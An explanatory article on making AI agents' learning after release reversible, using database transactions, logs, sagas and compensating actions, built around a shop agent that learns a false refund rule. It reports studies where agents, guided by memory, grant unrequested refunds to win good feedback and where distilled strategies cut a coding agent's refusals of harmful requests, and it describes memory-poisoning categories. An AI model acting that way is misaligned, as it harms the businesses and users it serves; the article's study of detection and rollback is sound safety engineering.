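# Making Post-Deployment Learning Reversible with Database Transactions and Compensation

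## What agents learn after release, and what databases mean by undoing

Post-deployment learning is any lasting change in an AI agent's behaviour caused by its use after release. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a payment, and carries them out through software tools. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, normally stay fixed after release. Developers have therefore given agents other ways to keep what they learn: notes in a memory store, reusable procedures, small sets of added weights and occasional further training. Some of what an agent keeps will be wrong, and someone will have to undo it.

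Database engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s and developed the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Other users cannot see the changes until they are final, and engineers have a systematic way to correct them afterwards. How far these designs can make an agent's learning reversible depends on where the learning is stored and what the agent has already done with it. Engineers have built and tested some of these methods for agent memory, but much of the work on model weights is still at the proposal stage.

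### A false refund rule

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can look up policies and pay refunds. The lookup tool has a fault and returns an old record that allows full refunds on opened goods, which the current policy excludes. The agent pays the customer, who leaves happy, and after the conversation it writes itself a rule to approve refunds when customers want to return opened items. Over the following weeks it retrieves the rule, pays more refunds and sends emails confirming them. Then the shop trains a new version of the model on its resolved conversations, including those that ended in these refunds.

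Each stage of the invented shop example has a counterpart in a tested or commercial system. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent that learns from its memory that refunds are associated with good feedback and starts offering refunds nobody asked for. The researchers wrote 40 test cases for this kind of failure in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a history of past actions and feedback, then a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the action that had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading memory but gives little evidence of how often such memories arise.

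The fault in the shop is also hard to catch when the agent saves the rule. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for corrupted agent memory, separates tampering with the text that goes into the store (content poisoning) from tampering with the observations the agent learns from (evidence poisoning). A third category, scope poisoning, covers histories that lead an agent to apply a policy too broadly. The shop's tool fault is an accident, but it works like evidence poisoning. The agent accurately summarised what the tool returned, so comparing the rule with the conversation would reveal no error.

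Training on an agent's own records is already commercial practice. Models for Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, learn from de-identified data from past Fin interactions, according to its product page. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reported almost two million resolved issues a week and called the training setup a "flywheel". According to VentureBeat, the company used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, and counted real resolutions as those outcomes. A customer who receives money that was not due will often look like one whose problem is solved, and removing names from the record does not correct the mistake. Nothing suggests, however, that a false refund rule has entered Fin this way.

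### The four places a learned update can live

A learned update is one unit of such change, and the refund rule can exist as four kinds of object.

| Place | How it changes | How it reaches a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Memory record | The agent writes or edits an entry in a store | A search copies the entry into the text the model reads |
| Skill or prompt | The agent or a developer edits a procedure or a standing instruction | The agent follows the procedure, or the instruction opens every conversation |
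| Adapter | Training produces a small file of added weights | The server loads the file alongside the base model |
| Base weights | Training shifts the model's own numbers | Every reply passes through them |

Some agents learn after release by saving memory records. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a banking support agent a store of rules in the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action". Each rule has a title and a search query, phrased as the question a future agent would ask in the middle of a task. The agent sees a rule only if it runs a search that finds it. With corrections after failed conversations, Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 17.0% without any change to its weights. However, the researchers work for the company that sells the memory system, and their feedback came from an evaluator that never made mistakes, which no business has.

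Each of two models also read the store that the other had built, and both improved. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules from Claude Sonnet 5. A bad rule would presumably transfer just as well. Deleting its record is simple, but several agents may have acted on the rule by then.

Memory can also cause bad behaviour when no sentence in it is obviously false. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when those strategies were in its context. An operator searching the stored strategies for a single bad entry might not find one.

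A skill has more authority over an agent's behavior than a record does. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, distinguishes raw cases, strategies distilled from them, and executable skills. The refund rule could pass through all three, starting as a saved conversation, then becoming a sentence of advice, and then a returns procedure that no longer checks whether the item was opened. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, using a sentence that tells an agent to choose the fastest option even at extra cost. The same sentence is an untrusted claim on a web page and a preference in long-term memory, and in a workflow it can direct many later tasks.

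Adapters store what the model learns in weights kept separate from the original ones. In the common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices that training adjusts while W stays fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. An operator can recover W exactly by unloading the adapter file, unless someone has merged the adapter by storing W + BA as the new W and discarding the separate matrices.

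In the base weights, the rule has no single location. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), developers moved knowledge into memory and skills partly because it is hard to manage piece by piece inside weights. But in *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with frozen weights cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or its users' needs, and that ever-larger contexts become slow and unreliable. They propose occasional consolidation, in which the system replays its long-term memory and distils it into the core model. For the shop, consolidation would turn the rule from a sentence anyone could delete into slight changes across a great many weights.

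### What a transaction guarantees

The standard example in database writing is a transfer of money. Suppose account A holds 500, account B holds 200, and a customer moves 100 from A to B. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray, McJones and colleagues, 1981) uses a program for such a transfer to illustrate IBM's experimental database. The program debits one account, credits the other, writes a line in a history file and reports success. The programmer puts a BEGIN command before these steps and a COMMIT command after them. COMMIT makes the changes lasting, and others may then rely on them. If something goes wrong earlier, the program or the system issues an ABORT, which undoes any changes already made and returns the balances to 500 and 200.

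Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (1983), listed four properties that make this work and gave them the acronym ACID.

- Atomicity means all or nothing. If the machine fails after the debit and before the credit, recovery puts the 100 back into A.
- Consistency means that a committed transaction leaves the data obeying the database's rules. A transfer must leave the two accounts with 700 between them, so a program that debits 100 and credits 110 must not commit.
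- Isolation means that other transactions cannot see the work in progress. Halfway through, A holds 400 and B still holds 200, and a program adding up the bank's deposits at that moment would come out 100 short.
- Durability means that once the bank has reported success, a power cut cannot lose the transfer.

Isolation matters most for learning. Suppose a loan program reads the half-finished balance of 400, turns the customer down and commits that decision. If the transfer then aborts, the decision rests on a balance that officially never existed, and the system cannot simply cancel it because it has already committed. Databases prevent this by hiding changes until they commit. Tablan and colleagues use a modest version of this idea. If the agent tries to save a lesson mid-conversation, the system acknowledges the request but commits nothing until the outcome is known.

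None of the four properties ensures that the data is true. A transfer to the wrong person can be atomic, consistent, isolated and durable. Haerder and Reuter state that their scheme treats every committed transaction as correct by definition, and that only "countertransactions" can remove the effects of one with faulty data. A memory store with perfect transactions would still have kept the false refund rule once it was committed. But the shop would have had a period before commit in which it could discard the rule without consequences, and a record of exactly what changed.

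### The log

That record is called the log. Each entry lists the transaction, the time, the type of operation, the object changed, and its old and new values. For the transfer, the log would hold "account A, old 500, new 400" and "account B, old 200, new 300", followed by an entry marking the commit.

If the system crashes and finds no commit entry, it uses the old values to undo the changes, working backwards through the log to restore 500 and 200. If the commit entry is there but the disk still shows the old balances, or if the disk is lost and the bank must start from last night's copy, the system uses the new values to redo every committed change, working forwards through the log.

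Recovery can crash too, so both operations have to be safe to repeat. Setting A to 500 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but adding 100 to A twice instead of once leaves A 100 too high. To prevent this, systems number each change and skip those they have already applied.

### Actions a log cannot reach

In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray sorted actions by whether they need to be undone and whether they can be. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo or redo protected actions, such as changing a balance. Real actions cannot be undone once they have happened, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. He illustrated the difference between protected and real actions with Theseus, whose ball of string works as a log. Theseus can reverse his entry into the Labyrinth by following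 the string back, but he cannot undo killing the Minotaur.

The support agent takes all three kinds of action within a minute. Writing scratch notes is an unprotected action, and writing the refund rule to a store with a log is a protected one. Sending the confirmation email is a real action, and the payment becomes one once it moves from the shop's books to the customer's bank.

Gray's rule for real actions, such as dispensing cash, was to delay them until commit. The system first logs a description of the action, then carries it out only after the transaction succeeds. It also numbers the action so that a restart does not dispense the cash twice. This protects against failed transactions, but it would not have prevented the shop's refunds, which came from successful transactions that relied on a rule nobody yet knew was false.

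Gray had a different principle for that situation: once a transaction commits, only further transactions can alter its effects. If a company has underpaid someone, it runs another transaction that pays the difference. He called these compensating transactions and traced the idea to contract law, where the parties adjust a bad deal by making another one. In System R, Gray and colleagues applied the principle to messages sent to the outside world as well as to data. The principle also underlies the saga, a long job in which each step commits separately and has its own compensating action.

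### Update in place

In a section heading, Gray asks whether updating in place is "a poison apple". Accountants working in ink never altered the books. When they found an error, they noted it and added a compensating entry, so the ledger remained a complete history of the business. Early computers followed the same practice, partly by accident. A program read yesterday's master tape and today's transactions and wrote a new master tape, leaving the old one intact. Disks then let systems overwrite just the part that had changed, and most did so because it was faster.

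Gray described two ways to keep old values. A versioned store adds each new value alongside the old ones instead of overwriting them. For example, it records that account A holds 500 until ten o'clock and 400 from then on, and a reader can look up either value. The other way is to overwrite values but keep the old ones in a log. Gray concluded that the two methods differ less than they seem to, because a log of old values is itself a set of versions.

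Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new examples, overwrites and keeps no such log. In its simplest form each step computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g(θₜ, dₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch of examples, g for the gradient (the direction in which the weights should move to fit those examples) and η for the size of the step. The new weights replace the old ones in the computer's memory. Usually nothing records how far a particular refund conversation moved a particular weight. Most developers do keep the file of weights from before the training run, which corresponds to the old master tape. They lack the day's transactions in a form that someone could run again with one left out.

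Reversing a single step is sometimes possible. *SWIFT* (2023), a system for recovering from crashes in large training runs, handles a machine failing when some weights have changed and others have not, the same problem as the half-finished bank transfer. For a common optimiser, it adds the last update back, θₜ = θₜ₊₁ + η · mₜ, where m is the running average of gradients that the optimiser applied. The result can differ slightly from the original weights because computers round their arithmetic. The method does not work for the optimiser AMSGrad. The information needed to reverse a step is also soon lost, because in normal operation the next step's gradient overwrites the previous one.

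Logging a whole training run is feasible. Saving the old values at every step would take about 5.6 gigabytes a step for a model of 2.8 billion weights at two bytes each. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) instead logs the identity and order of the examples, the random seed, the learning rate and the step number for each step. To remove unwanted examples, the system starts from a copy of the model saved before any of them were used and repeats the training with them blanked out. In a test on a model of that size, with a random 5% of examples removed, all 2,775,208,960 weights matched those from a separate reference run. The method requires fixed software and hardware, and if the unwanted examples are scattered through the run, the system may have to repeat nearly all of it. Logging must also be in place before training starts, so the log can't be added to a model that has already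 been fine-tuned in the usual way.

### Three things people call undoing

Operators say "undo" or "roll back" for at least three operations, and they give different results.

Restoring a state means going back to a saved copy. A bank that reloads last night's backup tape recovers last night's balances exactly but loses every deposit made today. Similarly, the shop can reload its memory store or its weights from the morning before the fault, which removes the refund rule along with everything useful the agent has learned since.

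Removing one change while keeping the later ones is harder. Gray considered two transactions that change the same object, where the earlier one must be undone and the later one kept. Suppose an account holds 500, one transaction adds 100 by mistake, and another then adds a valid deposit of 50, making 650. Restoring the old value from the log gives 500 and erases the valid deposit. Gray suggested logging the difference instead, so that the bank can subtract 100 and get the correct balance of 550. This works because additions can be applied in any order. If the second transaction had paid 10% interest instead, the balance would be 660, and subtracting 100 would leave 560 rather than the correct 550, because the account would still hold the interest paid on the mistaken 100.

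Weights behave like the account with interest because fine-tuning computes each gradient at the weights that all the earlier steps produced. Subtracting the refund examples' own contribution therefore leaves their effect on every later step. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the trick with differences would generalise. A research field called unlearning now studies how to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. A memory record is far easier to undo, provided that no other record, skill or training run used it.

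Making amends adds to the history without changing what is already there. The bank sends the 100 back, and both transfers stay on the statement. The shop can write to the customers it paid by mistake, reclaim the money or accept the loss, and correct its accounts with new entries. This is the only way to undo refunds that customers have already received, even if the shop cleanly removes the rule from memory or restores the model.

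## Planning consolidation as steps that can each be undone

The shop's false rule took weeks to get from a conversation into the weights of a new model. If a single transaction covered that whole process, the agent could not use anything it had learned until the end. Database engineers had the same problem with jobs that ran for hours or days, and they addressed it with the saga, which commits a job one step at a time.

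### How a saga runs

To keep a transaction atomic, a database usually locks every object the transaction touches until it commits. A job that runs all afternoon therefore blocks other work for that whole time. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, add that long jobs run into more crashes and deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for something the other has locked. They cite an analysis in which deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a job that touches twice as many objects would deadlock sixteen times as often.

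Their example is a customer who books seats on several flights and stops to think after each one. The airline has no reason to lock the first flight while the customer considers the fifth, but the customer does not want to end up with three seats out of five because a machine crashed. A saga divides the booking into transactions T₁ to Tₙ, one per seat, and gives them compensating transactions C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

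T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁ (for some j smaller than n)

Suppose the customer gives up halfway through T₃. That step has not committed, so the system restores the old values from the log, as it would for any failed transaction. It then runs C₂, followed by C₁. This procedure is called backward recovery. C₁ subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It can't restore the number from before T₁, because other customers have booked and cancelled since then. The flight's records may never return to their earlier state, but the customer no longer holds a seat.

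Forward recovery finishes the job by restarting it from a save-point, a saved copy of the running program's state. If the system takes a save-point after T₂, commits T₃ and crashes during T₄, it cancels T₄, runs C₃ and starts again from T₃. If the system takes a save-point before every step and nobody may call off the job, it never needs a compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest this for a bank that pays interest on each of its accounts. It works only if every step succeeds after enough tries.

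The program names each compensation when it commits the corresponding step, so someone has worked out how to undo the step before the need arises. The system logs the name with any details the compensation will need. A compensation can still fail, for instance because of a bug, and then the saga can neither go back nor finish. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping a second version of the code ready, or calling in a programmer, which they admit is not elegant.

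Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, express the rules of sagas in formal logic. Two of the relations they define are useful for compensations: "begin-on-commit", which means one transaction cannot start until another has committed, and "force-commit-on-abort", which means one transaction must commit if another aborts. A compensation bound by both rules cannot start until the transaction it would undo has committed, and it cannot fail once it is needed. The second requirement is hard to meet when compensating means retraining a model.

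A saga gives up isolation in exchange for shorter waits. Other customers cannot book the seat once T₁ commits, even though the trip may still fall through.

### The refund rule as a saga

The shop could plan its agent's learning the same way. The six steps below are a proposal, and no published system appears to carry out all of them.

| Step | Move on when | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
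|---|---|---|---|
| T₁: record the conversation and the tool's answers | The record is complete and the shop knows the outcome | Mark the record as faulty | The refund already paid |
| T₂: admit the rule to memory | Someone has checked the rule against the current policy | Withdraw the rule from search | Refunds and emails based on the rule; notes the agent wrote after reading it |
| T₃: turn the rule into a returns procedure | The procedure passes tests that include opened goods | Reinstate the previous version | Work done under the procedure; copies in other agents |
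| T₄: train an adapter | The adapter passes its tests, and a saved copy of the base weights loads correctly | Unload the adapter and retrain it without the rule | Replies given with the adapter loaded; training examples written from the rule |
| T₅: merge the adapter into the base weights | The merged model passes the release tests | Reload the old base weights | Loss of everything merged since; later adapters that no longer fit |
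| T₆: release the model | The model has run for an agreed period without trouble | Send customers back to the old model | Replies and payments already sent; any copies of the weights held outside |

The most valuable check is at T₂. The rule matches the conversation it came from, so the reviewer has to compare it with the current policy to find the error. If the shop catches the error there, it has one refund to write off. By T₆ it may have thousands, along with a merged model and a procedure that other agents have copied.

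The compensations run from the bottom of the table upwards. In an airline system this order mostly keeps the records tidy, but in learning it helps prevent the agent from relearning what was deleted. If the shop deleted the rule from memory while the procedure and the merged model stayed in service, the agent would go on refunding opened goods and pleasing customers, and it could soon write itself the same rule from the new conversations. Withdrawing the merged model first stops it from producing this misleading evidence. The old model would still find the rule in memory until C₂ runs, so the shop should suspend refunds on opened goods before starting the compensations.

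How far back to go depends on what went wrong. If the merged model fails its release tests because the training run damaged its handling of exchanges, the lesson may still be sound. The shop can then run C₅ and C₄, return to a save-point after T₃ and train again with better settings. If the model fails because the rule contradicts the policy, training again on the same records will reproduce the fault, so the shop has to go all the way back to C₁. A failed test does not always show the cause, so someone must find it before deciding how far back to go.

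### Where the pivot falls

Some steps have no compensation. Database researchers faced this problem in multidatabases, where a single job runs across several databases with different owners. A model by Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues let one job mix steps that have compensations with steps that have none. In *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992) based recovery on compensatable steps, whose effects a later transaction can offset, and retriable steps, which will succeed if the system keeps trying. A step with neither property became known as the pivot.

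Compensatable steps should come before the pivot and retriable steps after it. With this order, the system can always undo the completed steps until the pivot commits, and can always finish the remaining ones afterwards. If a step that might fail permanently comes after the pivot, the system can get stuck, unable to back out or finish.

Merging without a saved copy of the old weights creates this trap. The merge overwrites the old weights before the release tests run. If the model fails the tests, repeating them on the same weights will not help, and the shop has a model that it can neither release nor turn back into the old one. It can try to train the fault away, but no number of attempts is guaranteed to work. A merge with no saved copy is therefore a pivot in the wrong place. Saving the weights first makes the merge compensatable again, though the copy takes up storage.

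Once the shop has saved a copy, the point of no return is the deletion of that copy, and the shop can choose when to delete it. It should wait until the new model has been in service for some time, because a false refund rule may look harmless in tests and show up only in the monthly accounts.

Release can also be the pivot, depending on who holds the weights. The shop can switch customers back to the old version if they reach the model only through its servers. But if it publishes the weights for download or gives a copy to a partner, it can't roll back those copies itself. Its remaining steps are retriable, meaning it can repeat them until they succeed. It can publish a warning, write to everyone known to have a copy and offer a corrected version, although nobody has to install the correction.

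So the pivot comes when the last good copy of the old weights is destroyed or when an outsider can copy the new ones, whichever happens first. This applies only to what the agent has learned. Refunds paid under the rule since T₂ are already irreversible, whatever the shop later does with the weights.

### What current consolidation methods leave behind

Researchers who design consolidation methods have mostly worried about the opposite problem, that a model will forget. Their tests measure how well it keeps a lesson after the source text is gone.

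Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, start with a model that performs better when given some context, such as software documentation. The model generates questions that the context would help answer, then answers them with the context available. The researchers then train an updated version of the model to match those answers without the context. They change only the feed-forward layers, which play an important role in storing facts.

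They score the result with two ratios. The consolidation rate is the share of the context's benefit that survives once the context has gone:

consolidation rate = (score after the update − score before it) / (score with the context − score before the update)

If a model answers 20% of the relevant questions correctly on its own, 90% with the context and 83% after the update, the update provides 63 of the 70 percentage points that the context added, so the consolidation rate is 90%. The retention rate is the score on unrelated questions after the update divided by the score before it. After 50 factual edits in a row on a model with 14 billion weights, the better version of Cortex reached a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. It beat AlphaEdit, an existing editing method, by 66.2 percentage points on consolidation and 3.8 on retention.

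Neither ratio measures whether the context is true, so a model that completely absorbed the false refund rule would score 100% for consolidation. For agent tasks, Zhang and colleagues train only on successful attempts, but the shop's mistaken refunds would pass that filter if success meant a resolved conversation.

The version of Cortex behind the best result would be easier to undo than the other, because it leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds new channels beside them. An operator who recorded which channels belonged to the last update could remove them and recover the previous model exactly. Removing the tenth of fifty updates would be harder, because the next forty were built on a model that already contained it. The other version merges its changes into the existing matrices, so T₅ can't be undone without a saved copy of the earlier model. That model already serves as the teacher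 during training, so the operator only has to keep it afterward.

The larger gap is at T₄. In the test with successive edits, the rules forbid storing past contexts or returning to them. Cortex keeps the questions it invented, but an operator who wanted to retrain without one bad document would no longer have the good documents. One of the test tasks, suppressing knowledge, is close to a compensating action. The shop could consolidate an instruction to stop using the false rule, which would add another update on top of the bad one.

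In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let a model choose where to store what it reads. For each passage, the model lists up to ten of its own layers, and a small adapter is then trained on those layers. While the model is learning to choose, it proposes ten lists per passage. The system tries each list, scores it for new knowledge with a penalty for forgetting, and commits the best candidate. Comparisons among all ten scores are also used to train the model that starts the next round, so the nine rejected lists still influence later choices. Their weight changes never enter the running model, which is close to isolation in the database sense.

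The safeguard is absent during evaluation, where the model generates one list and commits the result regardless of quality. The method beat ordinary sequential fine-tuning at both learning and retaining, but it has no outside memory to restore from when it answers questions, so T₄ and T₅ merge into one step with no built-in way to undo it. A bad update also influences later ones, because the altered model selects the layers for the next passage.

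Le and Venkatesh (2026), in *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory*, keep what a model learns in an adapter and leave the base weights unchanged. During training they divide the adapter into slots, so that different subjects mostly change different parts of it. That might seem to promise selective undoing, but a consolidation step then blends the results together:

W ← (1 − λ)W + λW_exec

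Here W is the stored adapter, W_exec is the combination of slots currently in use, and λ sets the speed of blending. Anyone who has W_exec can easily reverse the blending, but the method saves only W. Once training ends, it also discards the mechanism that selects slots. The method averaged 69.1% across six models on a series of question-answering tasks, compared with 66.2% for the next-best method, which was 0.1 points ahead on one of the models. An operator can always unload the whole adapter, which removes every lesson in it, but removing one lesson requires a copy of the adapter from before that lesson.

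In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) describe the method closest to the saga, a nightly routine. They have a language model extract facts from the day's conversations and write 20 short practice conversations about each fact. They train an adapter on these practice conversations and plan to clear the model's context by morning. In a test on ten simulated software projects with 1,146 questions, the adapter answered 80.4% correctly, compared with 36.8% for a model using repeatedly summarised notes and 90.1% for one with the full original conversation. The same language model wrote the projects, extracted the facts and marked the answers, so results with real users could differ.

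Because the adapter stays separate, T₅ never happens. The shop could delete the refund rule from the list of facts, delete its practice conversations and train a fresh adapter on the rest. But it would have to find them all. The system extracts facts three times and often captures the same point in different words, so one idea ends up in roughly 40 to 60 practice conversations. A single false refund rule would therefore produce dozens of conversations in which imaginary customers are given refunds. Recovery at T₄ also depends on keeping the fact list and the original conversations after the context has been cleared.

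Dorovatas and colleagues have proposed, but not built, a framework that would make that harder. The system would compress its long-term memory and forget parts of it during the same quiet periods in which it trains the core model. This saves space, but it can destroy the records behind T₁ to T₃ just as their contents reach the weights.

Operators could close much of this gap without changing how any of these methods train, by saving the source text, a list of what went into each update, and the weights from before that update. The text of a 60,000-token conversation takes up only about a quarter of a megabyte. Privacy may be a greater obstacle than storage, since a customer can ask the shop to delete a conversation it would need for a clean retraining.

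### Memory and weights under one plan

A limited search of preprints for a system that covers both memory and weights returned seven papers. None appears to describe one, though other searches might find one. Three of the papers deal with memory alone. *MemTX* (2026) treats saving a belief as a transaction, *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts its transaction layer outside the model that answers, and *ChronoMem* (2026) returns an agent's whole memory to an earlier snapshot.

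Work on agents' actions uses sagas more directly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a compensation for every action with side effects, and treats permission for the action as permission to compensate for it later. It identifies rollback as the area where current systems fall furthest short of its design.

SagaLLM, a 2025 framework, turns a task into a workflow with compensations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for asking a language model to find the compensation for each operation, since the model may invent one that does not work. In the original saga, a programmer supplied each compensation in advance. The shop should also supply the compensations for T₄ and T₅ in advance, because it could lose a model if it relied on an invented one.

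The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that transactional consistency is almost entirely limited to single agents, and found no long-term case studies from production. There is therefore no evidence for the plan in the table as a whole, although its separate parts have support.

### Do the database terms fit?

Some researchers want to carry all four ACID properties over to agents. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, redefine them as follows.

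- Semantic atomicity means that the effects of a series of model calls and tool calls become visible only after the required checks succeed. Otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for the effects it can recover.
- Semantic consistency means that the result fits the task, its constraints and the evidence, even if the agent takes a different route each time.
- Semantic isolation means that agents working at the same time do not interfere in ways that make their results invalid, although they may share information under a declared policy.
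- Semantic durability means that committed results survive together with the evidence and the details needed for recovery, so that a later run does not depend on what was in the model's context.

The definitions are useful as a design checklist, but they guarantee less than the originals. Atomicity now covers only recoverable effects, so it excludes the refund. Consistency changes even more. A bank can check that two accounts still add up to 700, whereas Sun and colleagues rely partly on the model's confidence. They compare the probability the model assigns to its output with and without the evidence. If the two are close, they treat the decision as poorly grounded and have the agent try again. The shop's refund would probably pass this test, since the tool's wrong answer strongly supported it.

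Sun and colleagues built a data-analysis agent on these principles and report a 10.6% improvement on data tasks over leading agents, including Claude Code. This result suggests that checking each stage before building on it helps an agent get the right answer, but it does not measure whether the agent can undo anything after commit.

Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, use the same vocabulary more carefully. Their system uses agents to search for signals that predict share prices. It tries out a jump ahead in a scratch area, then commits the result if it passes four checks and discards it otherwise. They state that they use the transactional terms in a restricted sense to avoid claiming too much. Only one transaction runs at a time, which makes isolation trivial. They do not claim that a commit survives a crash, and "exact rollback" means a best-effort return to the earlier contents of the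 stores they track. The system also keeps records of discarded attempts and trains its forecasting model on them as examples of failure, so these attempts still influence later behaviour even though they are absent from the committed stores.

In *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray*, a 2006 interview in The Register, Gray said that 25 years of work on nested transactions had brought little success. Designers of long workflows had mostly fallen back on compensating entries, a method borrowed from accounting, which he considered the best anyone can do. But some effects reach outside the system, he said, as when metal is drilled and "you can't un-drill the hole". The remedy then lies outside the system too, and sometimes the software can only report that a person must step in.

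Gray's boundary is more useful to the shop than a verdict on the whole acronym, because memory records, adapter files and saved weights all sit inside the system, where the shop can ask for the original guarantees. A good test is the crash that Li and colleagues leave out of scope. A consolidation job has to install new weights and also mark the memory records as absorbed. If the machine fails between the two steps, the rule may end up in both places or in neither. To prevent this, the shop could write the new weights and the new version of memory under new names, leave the old ones untouched, and then change a single database entry that lists the versions in use. Until that change commits, the agent runs entirely on the old set. This too is a proposal for agents that learn in both weights and memory, but each part of it is ordinary database engineering.

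The saga also fits consolidation less well because Garcia-Molina and Salem had relatively independent steps in mind. When one traveller cancels, for example, the next traveller's booking is still valid. They let a system compensate for one parallel step without first compensating for another that has read its data. In consolidation, each step is built from the one before, and other agents may have read the rule as well. Running C₂ withdraws the rule from memory but leaves in place a note that another agent wrote after reading it. The shop must either record everything that reads the rule or block access to it until someone has checked it.

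## Holding new memories apart until they are checked

The shop can stop other agents from building on a bad rule by hiding each new memory until it has passed a check. Databases do this through isolation, and two systems from July 2026, MemTX and MemTxn, apply the idea to agents' memory. MemTX determines when a belief is safe to act on, while MemTxn checks that a new entry matches its source and can restore the memory store after a fault.

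### Two agents and one store

Suppose the shop has a support agent and an email agent that share a memory store. The support agent drafts a note that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and the email agent reads the draft and promises the customer the money. The support agent then finds a mistake and deletes the draft, but the email has already gone out. The email agent made what database engineers call a dirty read, as did the loan program that relied on a half-finished transfer.

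A stale late write saves an old fact after its correction. At ten o'clock the support agent reads the returns policy and starts to summarise it. At five past, the email agent saves a correction saying that opened goods no longer qualify. At ten past, the support agent saves its summary of the old policy. Many memory stores keep the latest write, so the old policy replaces the correction. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) criticises this practice for ignoring the evidence behind each write. It proposes scoring rival claims by their evidence and declining to choose when the scores are nearly equal.

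Snapshot isolation prevents both accidents. Each transaction reads the store as it stood when the transaction began, so it never reads another agent's drafts. If two overlapping transactions change the same record, the database keeps the first to commit and aborts the other. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a browser-based database for agent memory, committed exactly one of two conflicting updates in each of 5,000 trials. When eight overlapping transactions each wrote to a different record, all committed.

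Preventing other accidents requires stricter rules. In *TOKI*, Wang (2026) worked out how much isolation agents need when their memories contradict each other, and tested three levels with several writers on the PostgreSQL database. The weakest, read committed, hid drafts but let one update silently overwrite another. Snapshot isolation prevented these overwrites, but only serializable isolation also prevented write skew. Serializable isolation requires the result to match some order in which the transactions could have run one at a time.

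In write skew, two agents each change something the other has relied on. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives a programming example. One agent sees that nothing uses a function and deletes it, while another sees the function and adds a call to it. The program no longer works, but a check for conflicting edits to the same file doesn't detect the problem because the agents edited different files.

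Language models also take much longer than ordinary transactions to decide what to write. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a travel agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent then books the 14th. Khan calls this stale generation. It happens when agent i reads an item, another agent j changes its value, and i then commits work based on the old one:

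read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

To avoid booking a date the user has since changed, the system has to check at commit that everything the agent read is still current, and run the model again if it is not. A snapshot does not prevent the error, because the date was correct when the agent read it. Even a serializable database could accept the booking, since the result is the same as if the agent had booked just before the user changed the date.

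How often this matters depends on how the agents share information. Khan asked four agents to add their next steps to a shared block of memory in Letta, a memory system for agents, and 18 of 24 additions disappeared because later saves overwrote them. But a search of 600 logs from existing multi-agent systems found no stale generation, since few of those agents read and rewrote shared records. The effect of outdated information also varies. When Khan reran agents with up-to-date information, a document reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, while an editor whose writing didn't depend on what it had read changed nothing in 100 cases.

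A single search of memory can also mix versions if it reads the store in several steps. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, tested Cognee, a memory service that spreads each memory across three databases. They updated a document while running about 20 searches a second. With occasional updates, 199 of 12,010 searches returned contradictory versions, and with bursts of updates the number rose to 284. One result combined an old passage about someone living in Seattle with a new entry that listed San Francisco. Searching twice did not reliably prevent this. Every case was fixed by either a lock that kept searches and updates from overlapping or a check after each search that discarded the result if an update had overlapped with it.

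### How MemTX admits a memory

*MemTX* describes a layer between agents and their shared store. In its running example, a support agent drafts the belief that order 841 qualifies for a refund. The record of this belief contains the order, the attribute (refund eligibility) and the value. It also lists the source, a score for the source's authority, the writer's confidence, who may read the record, the period in which it applies and the earlier records it came from. Each record is in one of eight states.

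| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Raw | An observation as it arrived |
| Tentative | A draft in an open transaction |
| Validated | A draft that has passed its checks |
| Committed | A belief that other agents may rely on |
| Action-safe | A belief committed in a transaction meant for action in the outside world |
| Quarantined | A record that failed a check or lost its basis, and may be checked again |
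| Superseded | A record that lost to a newer value |
| Revoked | A record withdrawn for good |

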